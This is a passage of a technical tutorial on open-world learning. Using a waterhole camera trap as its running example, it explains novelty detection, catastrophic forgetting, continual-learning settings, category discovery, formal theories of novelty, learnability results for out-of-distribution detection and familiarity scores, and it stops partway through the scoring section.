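# Open-world learning without known class boundaries: detecting new categories and learning them

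## The problem and the terms it needs

Open-world learning is the part of machine learning that deals with recognition systems that encounter new categories after training and have to learn them as they appear. A typical example is a camera trap beside a waterhole in an African reserve, which photographs any animal that walks in front of it. Its owners trained the software on labelled pictures of zebra, buffalo, elephant and lion. For three weeks, only those four species come to drink. Then an aardvark passes one night. Porcupines turn up two weeks later and keep coming, and a leopard visits once in the dry season. Nobody specified in advance which new species would appear, how many there would be, or when they would come.

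Real camera traps behave much like this one. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, studied records from 546 camera traps, each covering at least six months, and found that the mix of species and the look of the background shifted strongly from one interval to the next. A camera trap photographs only the animals that pass it, so some species do not appear at all in a given interval. In their main experiments, Jeon and colleagues give the software a list of the species to expect, because ecologists usually know the local animals. That is a fair objection to the example, since a warden could have written down "aardvark" before hanging the camera. But a list can be incomplete, and somebody still has to find pictures to go with the names. Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026), in *Scout*, aim for a camera that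 works without a species list or labelled animal pictures from its site, because camera traps run unattended for months in places that people seldom reach.

### Why a classifier always names something it knows

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the chain turns a picture's pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the features. The three networks that Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) compare in *Open Horizons* produce lists of 512, about 768 and 2,048 numbers. If we treat the list as the coordinates of a point, every picture has a place in a "feature space" and we can measure the distance between any two pictures. After successful training, pictures of zebras mostly lie near each other and some distance from pictures of buffalo.

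A last layer computes one score per class from the features $\phi(x)$ of a picture $x$:

$$z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are weights. Four species give four scores, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The classifier answers with the class that has the highest probability. Suppose the aardvark's picture scores 1 for zebra, 3 for buffalo, 2 for elephant and 0 for lion. Softmax turns these scores into roughly 9, 64, 24 and 3 per cent, so the classifier labels the aardvark a buffalo. If all four scores were ten lower, as one might expect for a picture that resembles none of the four species, the percentages would not change, because the common factor cancels from the fraction. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, not on their overall level.

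The probabilities must also sum to one, so the classifier has no "none of the above" option, as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, reinforces this by pushing the probability of the labelled class towards 1 on every training picture, however unusual the picture is for its class.

A simple cut-off can catch a strange animal only if the classifier gives it a low probability for every class. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that this happens for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. In their examples, a network classified a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark. The cut-off works better with some networks. When Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*,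 tried it on features from a modern network trained on biological images, it came close to the best methods on African animals. They still regard it as a baseline to beat, since it inherits any overconfidence in the classifier. Adding a fifth class called "other" does not solve the problem either. It can cover the animals that somebody thought to put in it, but Bendale and Boult note that nobody can train on every possible unknown.

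### Closed world and open world

A classifier of this kind makes the closed-world assumption that every class encountered in use also appeared in training. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, describe this assumption as dominant in machine learning but invalid in practice. Even SpeciesNet, a wildlife classifier that covers about 2,000 species, is a closed-world model, like the others that Huo and colleagues review. It will assign an animal outside its list to one of the species on it.

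In an open world, inputs may belong to classes absent from training, and the set of such classes has no bound (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). A known class is one the system has already learned, and a novel class is one it has not yet learned. Both terms are relative to a time, so porcupine is novel at the waterhole in week four but may be known by week eight.

Novelty in this sense depends on what a picture shows, and a picture can look unusual without showing anything new. Huo and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to identify species from daylight photographs and then receives infrared ones taken at night. These images differ greatly from the training data, but the animals in them belong to known classes, so the system should name them rather than reject them.

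### Learning in sequence, and forgetting

Once people have labelled the aardvarks, the software has to learn them. Training the existing network on the new pictures alone fails badly. Every new picture has the same label, so training can fit them all by raising the aardvark score for any picture. It also changes weights deep in the network that the older classes depend on. Afterwards the software may recognise aardvarks well but barely recognise older classes such as zebras.

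Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces its history. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors guessed that the effect would be mild, because the many small changes to the weights might largely cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff reported in 1990, that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget far less in comparable circumstances. The same network can learn both the old and the new data if the examples are interleaved, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

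Continual learning is learning from data that arrive in sequence, with little or no access to earlier data. This restriction makes the problem hard, since an engineer with all the old pictures could retrain on old and new together, given enough computation. For camera traps the restriction is partly a convention. Jeon and colleagues let their models use all past pictures, because ecologists archive their labelled data and treat them as a resource. The restriction matters more where storage is limited, privacy rules forbid keeping data, or retraining takes too much computation. Methods for these cases include replaying a few stored examples and protecting the weights that matter most to old classes.

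### What each setting tells the learner

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) divides continual learning into settings according to the information the system has when it has to answer. Suppose the reserve's staff teach the camera its species in two blocks, or tasks: the original four, and later aardvark, porcupine and leopard.

In task-incremental learning, the system receives a task number with each picture it has to classify. If the number is two, it chooses among aardvark, porcupine and leopard, and it never has to tell an aardvark from a buffalo, which belongs to another task. The system learns a function that takes an input and a task and returns a label within that task. Keeping a separate network for each task would prevent forgetting entirely. This setting makes little sense at the waterhole, because whoever supplied the task number would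 already have narrowed the animal down to a few species.

Class-incremental learning adds new classes over time and requires one classifier to tell apart all classes seen so far. The camera's classifier receives only the picture and must pick one of seven species. This is much harder, mainly because it has to distinguish buffalo from aardvark although the two never appeared together in training. Domain-incremental learning keeps the classes fixed but changes the conditions, for example when the original four species appear first by day and then in infrared.

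These definitions apply when the system answers, and they don't specify what it learns about the sequence during training. Class-incremental experiments usually present each task as a separate block, and the system knows when each block starts. The start of a block is therefore a known class boundary, meaning the point in time at which data from a new class or task begin. *OpenHAIV* (2025), a software framework for open-world learning, criticizes these experiments for including only new classes in each new block. At a real waterhole, porcupines arrive among the zebras, and the number of rounds of learning is not known in advance.

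Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, set out to do without announced tasks. Earlier methods relied on them in several ways. The end of a task was the moment to work out which weights to protect, the start of one was the moment to add outputs for the new classes, and within a task one could shuffle the data so that each small batch was representative. In the task-free setting the system never learns which task the data come from or when tasks change. In their 2024 chapter van de Ven and colleagues write the resulting stream as a changing mixture:

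$$e_n[i] \sim \sum_{t} \pi_t^{n,i}\, \mathcal{D}_t$$

The $i$-th example in the $n$-th portion of data is drawn from $\mathcal{D}_t$, the data distribution of task $t$, with probability $\pi_t^{n,i}$. If these probabilities jump between 0 and 1, the stream has sharp boundaries between tasks. If they change gradually, as when porcupines become more common over a season, there is no single moment at which to announce a new task.

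| Setting | What the camera software receives while learning | What it receives with a picture to name |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Labelled pictures in blocks, with the start of each block announced | The picture and the number of its block |
| Class-incremental | Labelled pictures in blocks, usually with the start of each block announced | The picture |
| Task-free | Labelled pictures in a mixed or drifting stream, with nothing announced | The picture |

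*LargeMonitor* (2026) defines the online task-free setting as one in which the system sees each example once and is given no task boundaries or task identities, either in training or in use. Each example still comes with a label. From the first picture labelled "aardvark", the system can therefore learn that a new class exists, which class it is, and that this picture belongs to it. In task-free learning with labels of this sort, the system is still told about new classes, though not about new tasks.

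### Open-world recognition as a loop

Recognising the unknown and learning new classes were largely separate lines of research until *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) joined them in one definition. Researchers usually date the definition to the paper's publication in 2015. Let $\mathcal{K}_t$ be the set of known classes at time $t$, numbered 1 to $i$, with 0 reserved for "unknown". A solution has to supply three things.

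1. A recognition function, which gives each input the number of a known class or a 0. It consists of one scoring function per known class and a novelty detector that looks at all their outputs together.
2. A labelling process, which takes the inputs marked 0 and gives them class labels. If it finds $m$ new classes, the known set grows to $\mathcal{K}_{t+1} = \mathcal{K}_t \cup \{i+1, \dots, i+m\}$.
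3. An incremental learning function, which adds $m$ new scoring functions to the existing ones, so that the classifier grows without a complete retraining.

The cycle then starts again with the larger set. Bendale and Boult attach a condition to each scoring function $f$: it must limit its "open space risk",

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the region far from every known training example and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both that region and the examples. A buffalo function with high risk lays claim to large areas where no buffalo picture has ever fallen. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, a paper from Boult's own laboratory, later stopped treating the condition as a separate demand. Modern networks often scale all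 feature lists to the same length, which bounds the space, so almost any method can satisfy the condition. The review adds that overlap is at least as serious a problem: the aardvark may land right among the buffalo, where a rule about distant regions offers no help.

Bendale and Boult wrote that "ideally all of these steps should be automated", but they assumed that people would do the labelling. The warden who goes through the folder of rejected pictures names the new classes, but she also separates aardvarks from porcupines, decides how many new classes there are, and puts back the zebra that the detector rejected because of fog. A person has therefore settled nearly every question about class boundaries before the software learns anything.

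Researchers disagree about how much of this work a machine could take over. Kim and colleagues think people have to remain involved, because the right label depends on the purpose (whether to call an animal a dog or name its breed is a choice for the user) and because, without human checks, every mistake in detection carries over into learning. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) makes a related case from camera traps, where people can identify an animal from a fragment by drawing on context and experience. Jafarzadeh and colleagues argue for learning without labels, since a robot or a self-driving car has to recognise a new kind of object when it appears again, whatever its name. These goals are partly different. A system can meet Jafarzadeh and colleagues' goal by forming a consistent group of its own, while Kim and colleagues need the group to match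 a category that people use. In *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, Mazumder and Liu (2022) describe a middle course in which the machine decides when to ask and a person supplies the label. Their example is a hotel robot that notices an unfamiliar guest, asks for a name, takes a few pictures and greets the guest by name next time.

### The version without boundaries

Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2022) state the harder problem in *SHELS*. The number of concepts is unbounded, and the system has to add classes without being told where a new one begins, whereas most continual learners need someone to tell them when a new task arrives. A person may still name the new class afterwards. The system therefore has to make four decisions about the picture of the aardvark at the waterhole: whether it is unfamiliar, whether it begins a new category, which other pictures belong with it,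 and how to change the model.

Novelty detection is deciding whether an input belongs to none of the known classes. Papers also call it out-of-distribution detection, open-set recognition or unknown rejection, with small differences in meaning. If the detector misses a novel input, such as an aardvark classified as a buffalo, that input never reaches the later steps. The detector usually compares some measure of unfamiliarity with a threshold, which somebody has to set. Gummadi and colleagues object that some well-known detectors use sample novel data to set it. If a designer adjusted the camera's threshold using leopard pictures, the camera would have information about leopards before the first one appeared.

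An unfamiliar picture does not always call for a new category. A picture of a moth on the lens doesn't need one, and neither does a picture of an animal's blurred rump at the edge of the frame. The leopard is a real species but appears in only one picture, and Jeon and colleagues hold out any species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval to keep their evaluation stable. The first porcupine picture should open a new category, and the second should join it. The assign-or-create decision is the choice, made for each input, between an existing category and a new one.

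Sorting unlabelled inputs into known classes and newly formed groups is called category discovery, and it is difficult because the pictures alone do not determine a single correct grouping. Aardvarks and porcupines both appear at night, so a system might group them together as dark pictures of low, rounded animals, or it might split lions into those with manes and those without. Many experiments make the task easier by delivering new data in batches that each contain only one class, so the examples are already grouped even if no label or announcement comes with them.

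Accommodation, the last of the four, means changing the model so that the novel class becomes a known one, with as little forgetting as possible. It also affects the other three. If training changes the weights that produce the features, every earlier picture moves in feature space, and a threshold that suited four species may no longer suit five when the first porcupine arrives.

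## What makes a category new

A novelty threshold can be wrong only if there is a fact about which pictures are novel. That fact depends on two things: a rule for naming animals and a list of what the system has learned. Let $c$ be the rule by which the reserve's staff would name the animal in a picture $x$ if they had a clear view of it, and let $\mathcal{K}_t$ be the set of known classes at time $t$. Then

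$$x \text{ is novel at time } t \iff c(x) \notin \mathcal{K}_t$$

This condition does not refer to how the picture looks, so appearance is only evidence about $c(x)$. It can also be unclear which classes are on the list, because a model pretrained with a very large vocabulary may come with no record of the classes it has learned.

### Cases that look like novelty

Fog over the waterhole, a new camera with a wider lens, or a switch to infrared makes every zebra look unlike the training pictures, but zebras are still not a new category. Many detectors would reject these pictures because they measure how far a picture lies from the training pictures in feature space. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such detectors measure distance rather than novelty, and that larger models and more data do not fix this mismatch.

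They make a similar objection to detectors that rely on the classifier's uncertainty. If a zebra and a buffalo are drinking side by side, the classifier may split its probability between them, although both are known. The rule $c$ gives each picture only one name, so it handles pictures of several animals poorly. If a zebra fills the frame and a porcupine stands in the corner, the picture is known or novel depending on which animal the staff chose to label. A hybrid, such as the foal of a zebra and a donkey, is novel if the staff have a separate name for it and known if they file it under "zebra".

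Single outliers are harder to classify. If an albino buffalo and the first aardvark each visit once, each may appear in feature space as one point far from all others. The staff's rule makes the buffalo known and the aardvark novel, but a system without that rule can only wait for more pictures. Even repeated visits do not settle the question, because the albino buffalo may come back every night.

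Gradual drift never creates a new class by itself. Over the dry season the grass turns brown and the animals get dustier, so September's pictures differ greatly from March's even though each day looks much like the one before. But drift can hide a new class if the software keeps updating its average buffalo picture to follow the season, because pictures of another dark, heavy animal mistaken for buffalo will pull the average towards them.

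The last case is a finer division of a known class. For example, a herd of mountain zebra, which have white bellies, may arrive where only plains zebra, which have striped bellies, drank before. The same pictures contain a new class if the staff label by species, but not if they label both species "zebra".

### The child and the cow

Gummadi and colleagues built their SHELS system on a psychological account of how a learner might notice a new category from its features. They start from Jean Piaget's idea that children characterise a concept by a schema, a collection of essential features. From Amos Tversky's 1977 account of similarity as feature matching, they then take three signs of novelty. The first is a new feature, such as a porcupine's quills. The second is the absence of a known feature, as with a donkey, which looks much like a zebra without stripes. The third is a new combination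 of known features. A kudu has horns like a buffalo and stripes like a zebra, but none of the four species already known has both.

Their example is a child who lives with a dalmatian, knows horses, and then meets a cow. We can write out the features as sets:

- Dog: four legs, fur, tail, spots, medium size
- Horse: four legs, fur, tail, large size
- Cow: four legs, fur, tail, spots, large size

The child has met every one of the cow's features before, but never large size together with spots. Gummadi and colleagues call two sets exclusive if each contains something that the other lacks:

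$$\text{exclusive}(S,T) \iff S \setminus T \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ T \setminus S \neq \emptyset$$

Dog and horse pass this test because the dog has spots and medium size and the horse has large size. Dog and cow pass because their sizes differ. Horse and cow fail because, although the cow has spots, the horse as listed has no feature that the cow lacks. A child who only checks whether all the horse's features are present will therefore call the cow a horse, the mistake Gummadi and colleagues expect before a parent corrects it. The child then needs a cow schema, and by the strict definition the horse schema also needs another feature, perhaps a mane.

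The account works better as a list of clues to novelty than as a definition of it. A zebra behind a bush has no visible legs, and a buffalo calf has no horns, yet neither belongs to a new category. The learner also needs the right features beforehand, because a child who paid no attention to coat patterns would find nothing unusual in the cow. The features do not determine the parent's choice of word either, since a parent who says "cow" could have said "Friesian" or "farm animal".

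### Why data alone do not fix the categories

The parent's choice points to a general argument about granularity, meaning how finely a set of categories divides things. It has four premises.

1. Without labels, a system has only the inputs and the relations of similarity among them.
2. These relations usually support several sensible groupings, some finer than others.
3. Which grouping is correct depends on what the categories are for.
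4. The inputs and their similarities do not contain that purpose.

It follows that the inputs alone cannot fix which groups are categories.

*Generalized Fine-Grained Category Discovery with Multi-Granularity Conceptual Experts* (2025) gives evidence for the second premise. Its method links each picture to its nearest neighbours and treats each connected network as a concept. With few neighbours, the pictures form many fine concepts, and with more neighbours they form fewer, coarser ones. The third premise is the dog-or-breed point that Kim and colleagues made, which is also why they consider automatic discovery of class labels still very difficult. A driver who has to brake needs to know that an animal is a dog, while a breeder needs to know its breed.

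Whoever picks a rule for grouping also picks how fine the categories are, even if the rule is to prefer the widest gaps between groups, as a critic might propose. Animals are a favourable case for that rule, since species mostly do not interbreed. But the gap between lions and hoofed animals may well be wider than the gap between zebra and buffalo, and the rule would then merge zebra and buffalo. The data can still rule out many groupings, because no ordinary purpose calls for a group made of half the zebras and a third of the porcupines.

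Systems rarely have only unlabelled data. The labelled known classes show how fine the new categories should be, so a camera trained on lion and buffalo should presumably go on to separate aardvark from porcupine. *SelEx* (2024) uses this idea, refining its groups level by level with the aim of matching the granularity of the true labels. I find this argument convincing when the labels are equally fine, but they often are not. "Lion" names one species and "zebra" covers three, so it is unclear from the labels whether a mountain zebra is a new category. Sometimes the labels are coarser than the user wants. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) looks for finer classes inside coarse labelled ones, assuming that each fine class has exactly one coarse parent and that the number of fine classes is known or can be estimated.

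The other reply is that a system can use several levels at once by arranging categories in a hierarchy. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) presents a detector that places known objects at the ends of a tree of categories and can assign an unfamiliar object to a coarser branch. A self-driving car could then treat a deer as an "unknown animal" that may move, and a barrier as an unknown obstacle to steer around. The detector multiplies each class's score by its parent's score raised to a power, which it learns separately for each class. The power sets how strongly a class depends on its parent, so a sparrow, which shares most of the features of a typical bird, can have a stronger tie to "bird" than a penguin.

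Someone still has to supply the hierarchy of categories. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and resolved ambiguous words by hand, such as "toaster", which can mean an appliance or a person proposing a toast. *SEAL* (2025), a discovery method that uses several levels at once, includes a test in which it receives neither coarse labels nor the number of classes. It estimates the number of classes, has a ChatGPT model propose coarse names for the known fine classes, and still beats earlier methods on both datasets. Its hierarchy in that test comes from a language model's knowledge of how people group things, not from the pictures alone. A hierarchy removes the need to pick one level but not the need to choose a basis for grouping, since a tree based on ancestry and a tree based on diet would put the aardvark in different places.

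### Novelty relative to an observer and a task

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, build this dependence on purpose into the mathematics. They separate the world, what the sensors deliver, and what the agent (any system that observes and acts) makes of it. A world state $w$ reaches the agent only as an observation $x = \mathcal{P}(w)$, where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for the sensors and any processing outside the agent. The set $E_t$ contains every world state experienced up to time $t$, whether or not the agent remembers it. A state $\check{w}$ is a world novelty for a task $\mathcal{T}$ if

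$$\min_{w \in E_t} \mathcal{D}_{w,\mathcal{T}}(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ measures how dissimilar two states are for the task, and $\delta_w$ is the largest dissimilarity that does not matter for the task. Observation novelty is defined the same way, with a dissimilarity $\mathcal{D}_{o,\mathcal{T}}$ and threshold $\delta_o$ for sensor observations. Agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a special "novel" state. The granularity problem arises in choosing $\mathcal{D}_{w,\mathcal{T}}$ and $\delta_w$, because a low threshold separates mountain zebra from plains zebra and a higher one merges them.

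The three kinds can come apart, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations. At the waterhole, with the task of naming species, they look like this:

| Event | World | Observation | Agent | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects a picture of an aardvark | Novel | Novel | Novel | Unanimous |
| The software labels the aardvark a buffalo | Novel | Novel | Not novel | Ignored |
| A mountain zebra passes too far away for its belly to show, and the software answers "zebra" | Novel | Not novel | Not novel | Imperceptible and ignored |
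| The software rejects a zebra in fog | Not novel | Novel | Novel | Faux |

Improving the detector cannot help when a novelty is imperceptible, because the difference does not appear in the image. In general, only an observer with full access to the world and to the right dissimilarity function could be certain that something is a world novelty.

Boult and colleagues also measure regret, the extra loss an agent incurs compared with the best action. They tested this on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Reasonable changes to gravity or pole length did not hurt an agent that kept its old model of the world, but a steady sideways force did. Something can therefore be new in the world without affecting the task. Their framework can also count a change in how often things occur as world novelty, even if no new kind of object appears, so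 it is broader than the class-based definition used for the camera.

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, looks for novelty in the environment rather than in the observer. He describes it as a transformation of the environment's space, structures, processes or constraints, and adding a category of object is one of the structural changes. Sudden, unannounced changes make a competent agent perform worse, and it has to work out from limited experience when they happened and what revised expertise would restore its performance. Langley hypothesizes that agents will recover more easily from new categories than from changes in how things interact. He also assumes that changes are reasonably stable, which would exclude an animal that passes once and never returns.

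The two approaches disagree about whether anyone can list the possible novelties. Boult and colleagues argue that a theory that generates novelties from a fixed set of transformations is incomplete, because everything the set can produce forms a closed world. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, counters the related idea that open-world learning must be entirely unconstrained by pointing out that all effective learning needs some prior restriction on what the learner may conclude. Both points can hold. A list of transformations is useful for building tests, and *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) writes such transformations as formal operations, such as adding a type to a hierarchy. However, an agent that passes those tests may still be unable to handle a change outside the list.

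Later work on agents has mostly kept the relative view. *NovelGym* (2024) calls novelty "an intrinsically agent-relative concept". For software agents that work in a computer terminal, *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) defines novelty as a change that leaves the task the same but breaks an assumption behind a strategy that used to succeed. On that definition, an aardvark would not be novel to a camera that only counts lions, provided that the software never mistakes the aardvark for a lion.

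### When an algorithm can learn to detect the unknown

Even with the categories fixed, a detector has to learn from known classes alone what does not belong to them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when this is possible. Their setting pairs a distribution of known inputs with a distribution of novel ones and calls the pair a domain. The algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled known inputs and returns a classifier from a set $\mathcal{H}$. If a share $\alpha$ of later inputs is novel, the error of a classifier $h$ is

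$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on known inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on novel ones. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best error in $\mathcal{H}$ as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every domain and every $\alpha$.

The algorithm never receives $\alpha$, so it returns the same classifier however common novel inputs are. Plotted against $\alpha$, the error of that classifier is a straight line. It can match the best possible error everywhere only if the best error is a straight line too:

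$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Fang and colleagues prove that this "linear condition" is necessary. It fails when known and novel inputs overlap. Suppose a fifth of the known pictures and two fifths of the novel ones are indistinguishable dark blurs, and every other picture is easy. Accepting the blurs as known gives an error of $0.4\alpha$, and rejecting them gives $0.2(1-\alpha)$, so accepting is better only if less than a third of the pictures are novel. We can't tell whether that is the case from zebra pictures, however many we have. So no algorithm can learn detection over all possible domains, except in the trivial case where $\mathcal{H}$ offers no choice between accepting and rejecting.

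Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even without the overlap, when no input could be both known and novel, and even if $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways its classifiers can divide a set of inputs. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. But a thousand zebra pictures are only a thousand points in the space of possible inputs, and without further assumptions, novel animals may lie in the gaps between them.

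If known and novel inputs never overlap, a large enough standard fully connected network makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but an algorithm that can assume nothing about resemblance would need to see nearly every possible zebra picture. A more useful result applies when the known data can come from only finitely many distributions and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable if and only if a "compatibility condition" holds: for each known distribution, a single classifier must be nearly the best on the known inputs and on every novel distribution that might accompany them. Detection is also learnable, given suitable classifiers and a compact input space, when novel inputs always lie more than some distance $\tau$ from known ones. Comparing each input with its nearest training examples then works.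 Fang and colleagues left open the theory for novel classes that resemble the known ones.

Detecting novel inputs can be unlearnable even when no threshold has to be chosen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* by replacing error with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random novel input as more unfamiliar than a random known one. Detection is still unlearnable in general when known and novel inputs overlap, and it can be unlearnable without overlap when the VC dimension is finite. They conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere.

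Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed this requirement. Under "non-uniform" learnability, the algorithm must still succeed in every domain, but the number of examples it needs may vary between domains without a common limit. Even then, separation alone is not enough, because when a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ over all separated domains. If one picture in five is novel, this lower bound is 0.16, while a camera that never rejects anything has an error of 0.2. Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, using a set of classifiers that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. The set has VC dimension 1, but no finite sample of known numbers is enough to identify the missing one.

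Extra assumptions change the outcome:

- **Distance.** If novel inputs lie more than $\tau$ from known ones, the algorithm can draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around every training example and accept only what falls inside. It never accepts a novel input, and its coverage of the known ones grows with the sample. If the known inputs also fit within a region of limited size, a common limit on the number of examples exists.
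- **Smoothness.** If the density of either the known or the novel inputs cannot change too abruptly, similar results hold without a minimum distance, which partly answers the open question about similar classes.
- **Convexity.** If the known inputs fill a region without dents or holes, the algorithm can accept everything between its examples. In two or more dimensions this can fail when most known inputs lie on the region's edge. Ruling that out restores non-uniform learnability, but not a common limit.

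The distance result requires someone to give the algorithm $\tau$ in advance, and the smoothness results require similar constants. Setting $\tau$ for the camera means assuming how far a picture of an aardvark will land from every zebra and buffalo. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that such separation often appears in popular benchmarks and in the feature space of a suitably trained network, which may explain why detectors work better in practice than in the worst cases. But a network trained on four species may still place a fifth close to them.

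## How a system measures unfamiliarity

A novelty detector gives each picture a familiarity score $s(x)$ and rejects the picture if the score falls below a threshold. In this section, a higher score always means a more familiar picture. Some detectors compute the score using only the class scores $z(x)$ from the last layer, and others use the picture's position in feature space.

### Confidence far from the data

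The last layer of a classifier assigns every point in feature space to one of its classes. The boundary between zebra and buffalo is a flat surface, and every point on the buffalo side counts as buffalo, however far away it is. The gap between the two scores grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Suppose these are the only two classes, and a typical buffalo picture scores 2 points higher for buffalo than for zebra. Softmax then gives buffalo a probability of 88 per cent. At a point ten times as far from the boundary, the gap is 20 and the buffalo probability rounds to 100 per cent, even if no training picture fell near that point.

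Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, described this problem for support vector machines, classifiers that place a flat boundary in the widest gap between two sets of examples. In their illustration a classifier has learned to separate dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon lands on the dogs' side of the boundary, a long way from any dog, and the classifier labels it a dog. Scheirer and colleagues argue that far from all known data there is no good reason to prefer one label to another, so a classifier should pay a price for assigning one there. That price is the open-space risk $R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)$ described earlier, the share of the region accepted by $f$ that lies far from all known examples. Bendale and Boult later specified this open space as what remains of the large ball $S_o$ after removing a small ball of radius $r$ around every training example:

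$$\mathcal{O} = S_o \setminus \bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

Open-set recognition, as Scheirer and colleagues define it, means finding the function that minimises

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$$

where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. Neither term is enough alone. A function that accepts only a tiny ball around each training zebra has no open-space risk, but it rejects nearly every new zebra. Scheirer and colleagues proposed adding a second plane parallel to the boundary, so that each class receives a slab instead of half the space. The slab can exclude the raccoon, although it still extends without limit in the directions parallel to the planes.

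### The nearest non-outlier rule

A system that keeps adding classes needs a classifier that is easy to extend. The nearest-class-mean classifier is a natural candidate because it stores one average point $\mu_k$ per class and gives each picture the label of the closest one. However, its probabilities usually come from a softmax over distances, which, as before, can be nearly certain about a picture far from every class. For example, suppose two class means are at 0 and 2 on a line and a picture is at 20. The squared distances are 400 and 324, and a softmax over their negative halves gives the nearer class a probability within $10^{-16}$ of 1.

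In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult replaced these probabilities with a function that falls to zero at a fixed distance $\tau$ from the mean:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{1}{V_\tau}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\left\lVert A^\top \phi(x) - A^\top \mu_k \right\rVert\right)$$

$A$ is a learned matrix that rescales the features so that distances separate the classes well, and $V_\tau$ is the volume of a ball of radius $\tau$, which is the same for every class and so does not affect the decision. If $f_k(x)$ is zero or less for every class, the picture is novel. With $\tau = 3$, the picture at 20 lies 18 from the nearer mean, so the rule rejects it. Once people have labelled a new class, the system adds it by appending the mean of its pictures to the list of means. Bendale and Boult also proved that, for functions that decrease with distance from known data, a suitable threshold can make open-space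 risk as small as one likes, though they warn that the threshold with zero risk may accept hardly anything new.

They tested this nearest non-outlier rule on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, it scored almost 74 per cent better than a nearest-mean classifier that cannot reject images as unknown. To choose $\tau$, they held back some training categories, treated them as unknown, and picked the value that best separated them from the known ones. The rule therefore had no examples of the unknown classes in the final test, but its threshold reflected how far unfamiliar categories tend to fall from familiar ones.

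### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score needs no extra machinery. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{soft}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

A classifier's confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs even if it isn't a trustworthy probability, because a detector only needs familiar inputs to tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91 per cent. But it usually gave still higher confidence to real digits that it recognised correctly, so the score ranked these digits above noise about 90 per cent of the time.

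The largest raw score skips the softmax step and keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards:

$$s_{\text{raw}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the class scores together. The energy of a picture is $E(x) = -T \log \sum_k \exp(z_k/T)$, where $T$ is a constant that they usually set to 1, and the familiarity score is its negative:

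$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

This is a smoothed maximum. It never falls below the largest raw score and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, about 1.4 for four species. A simple identity ties the three together:

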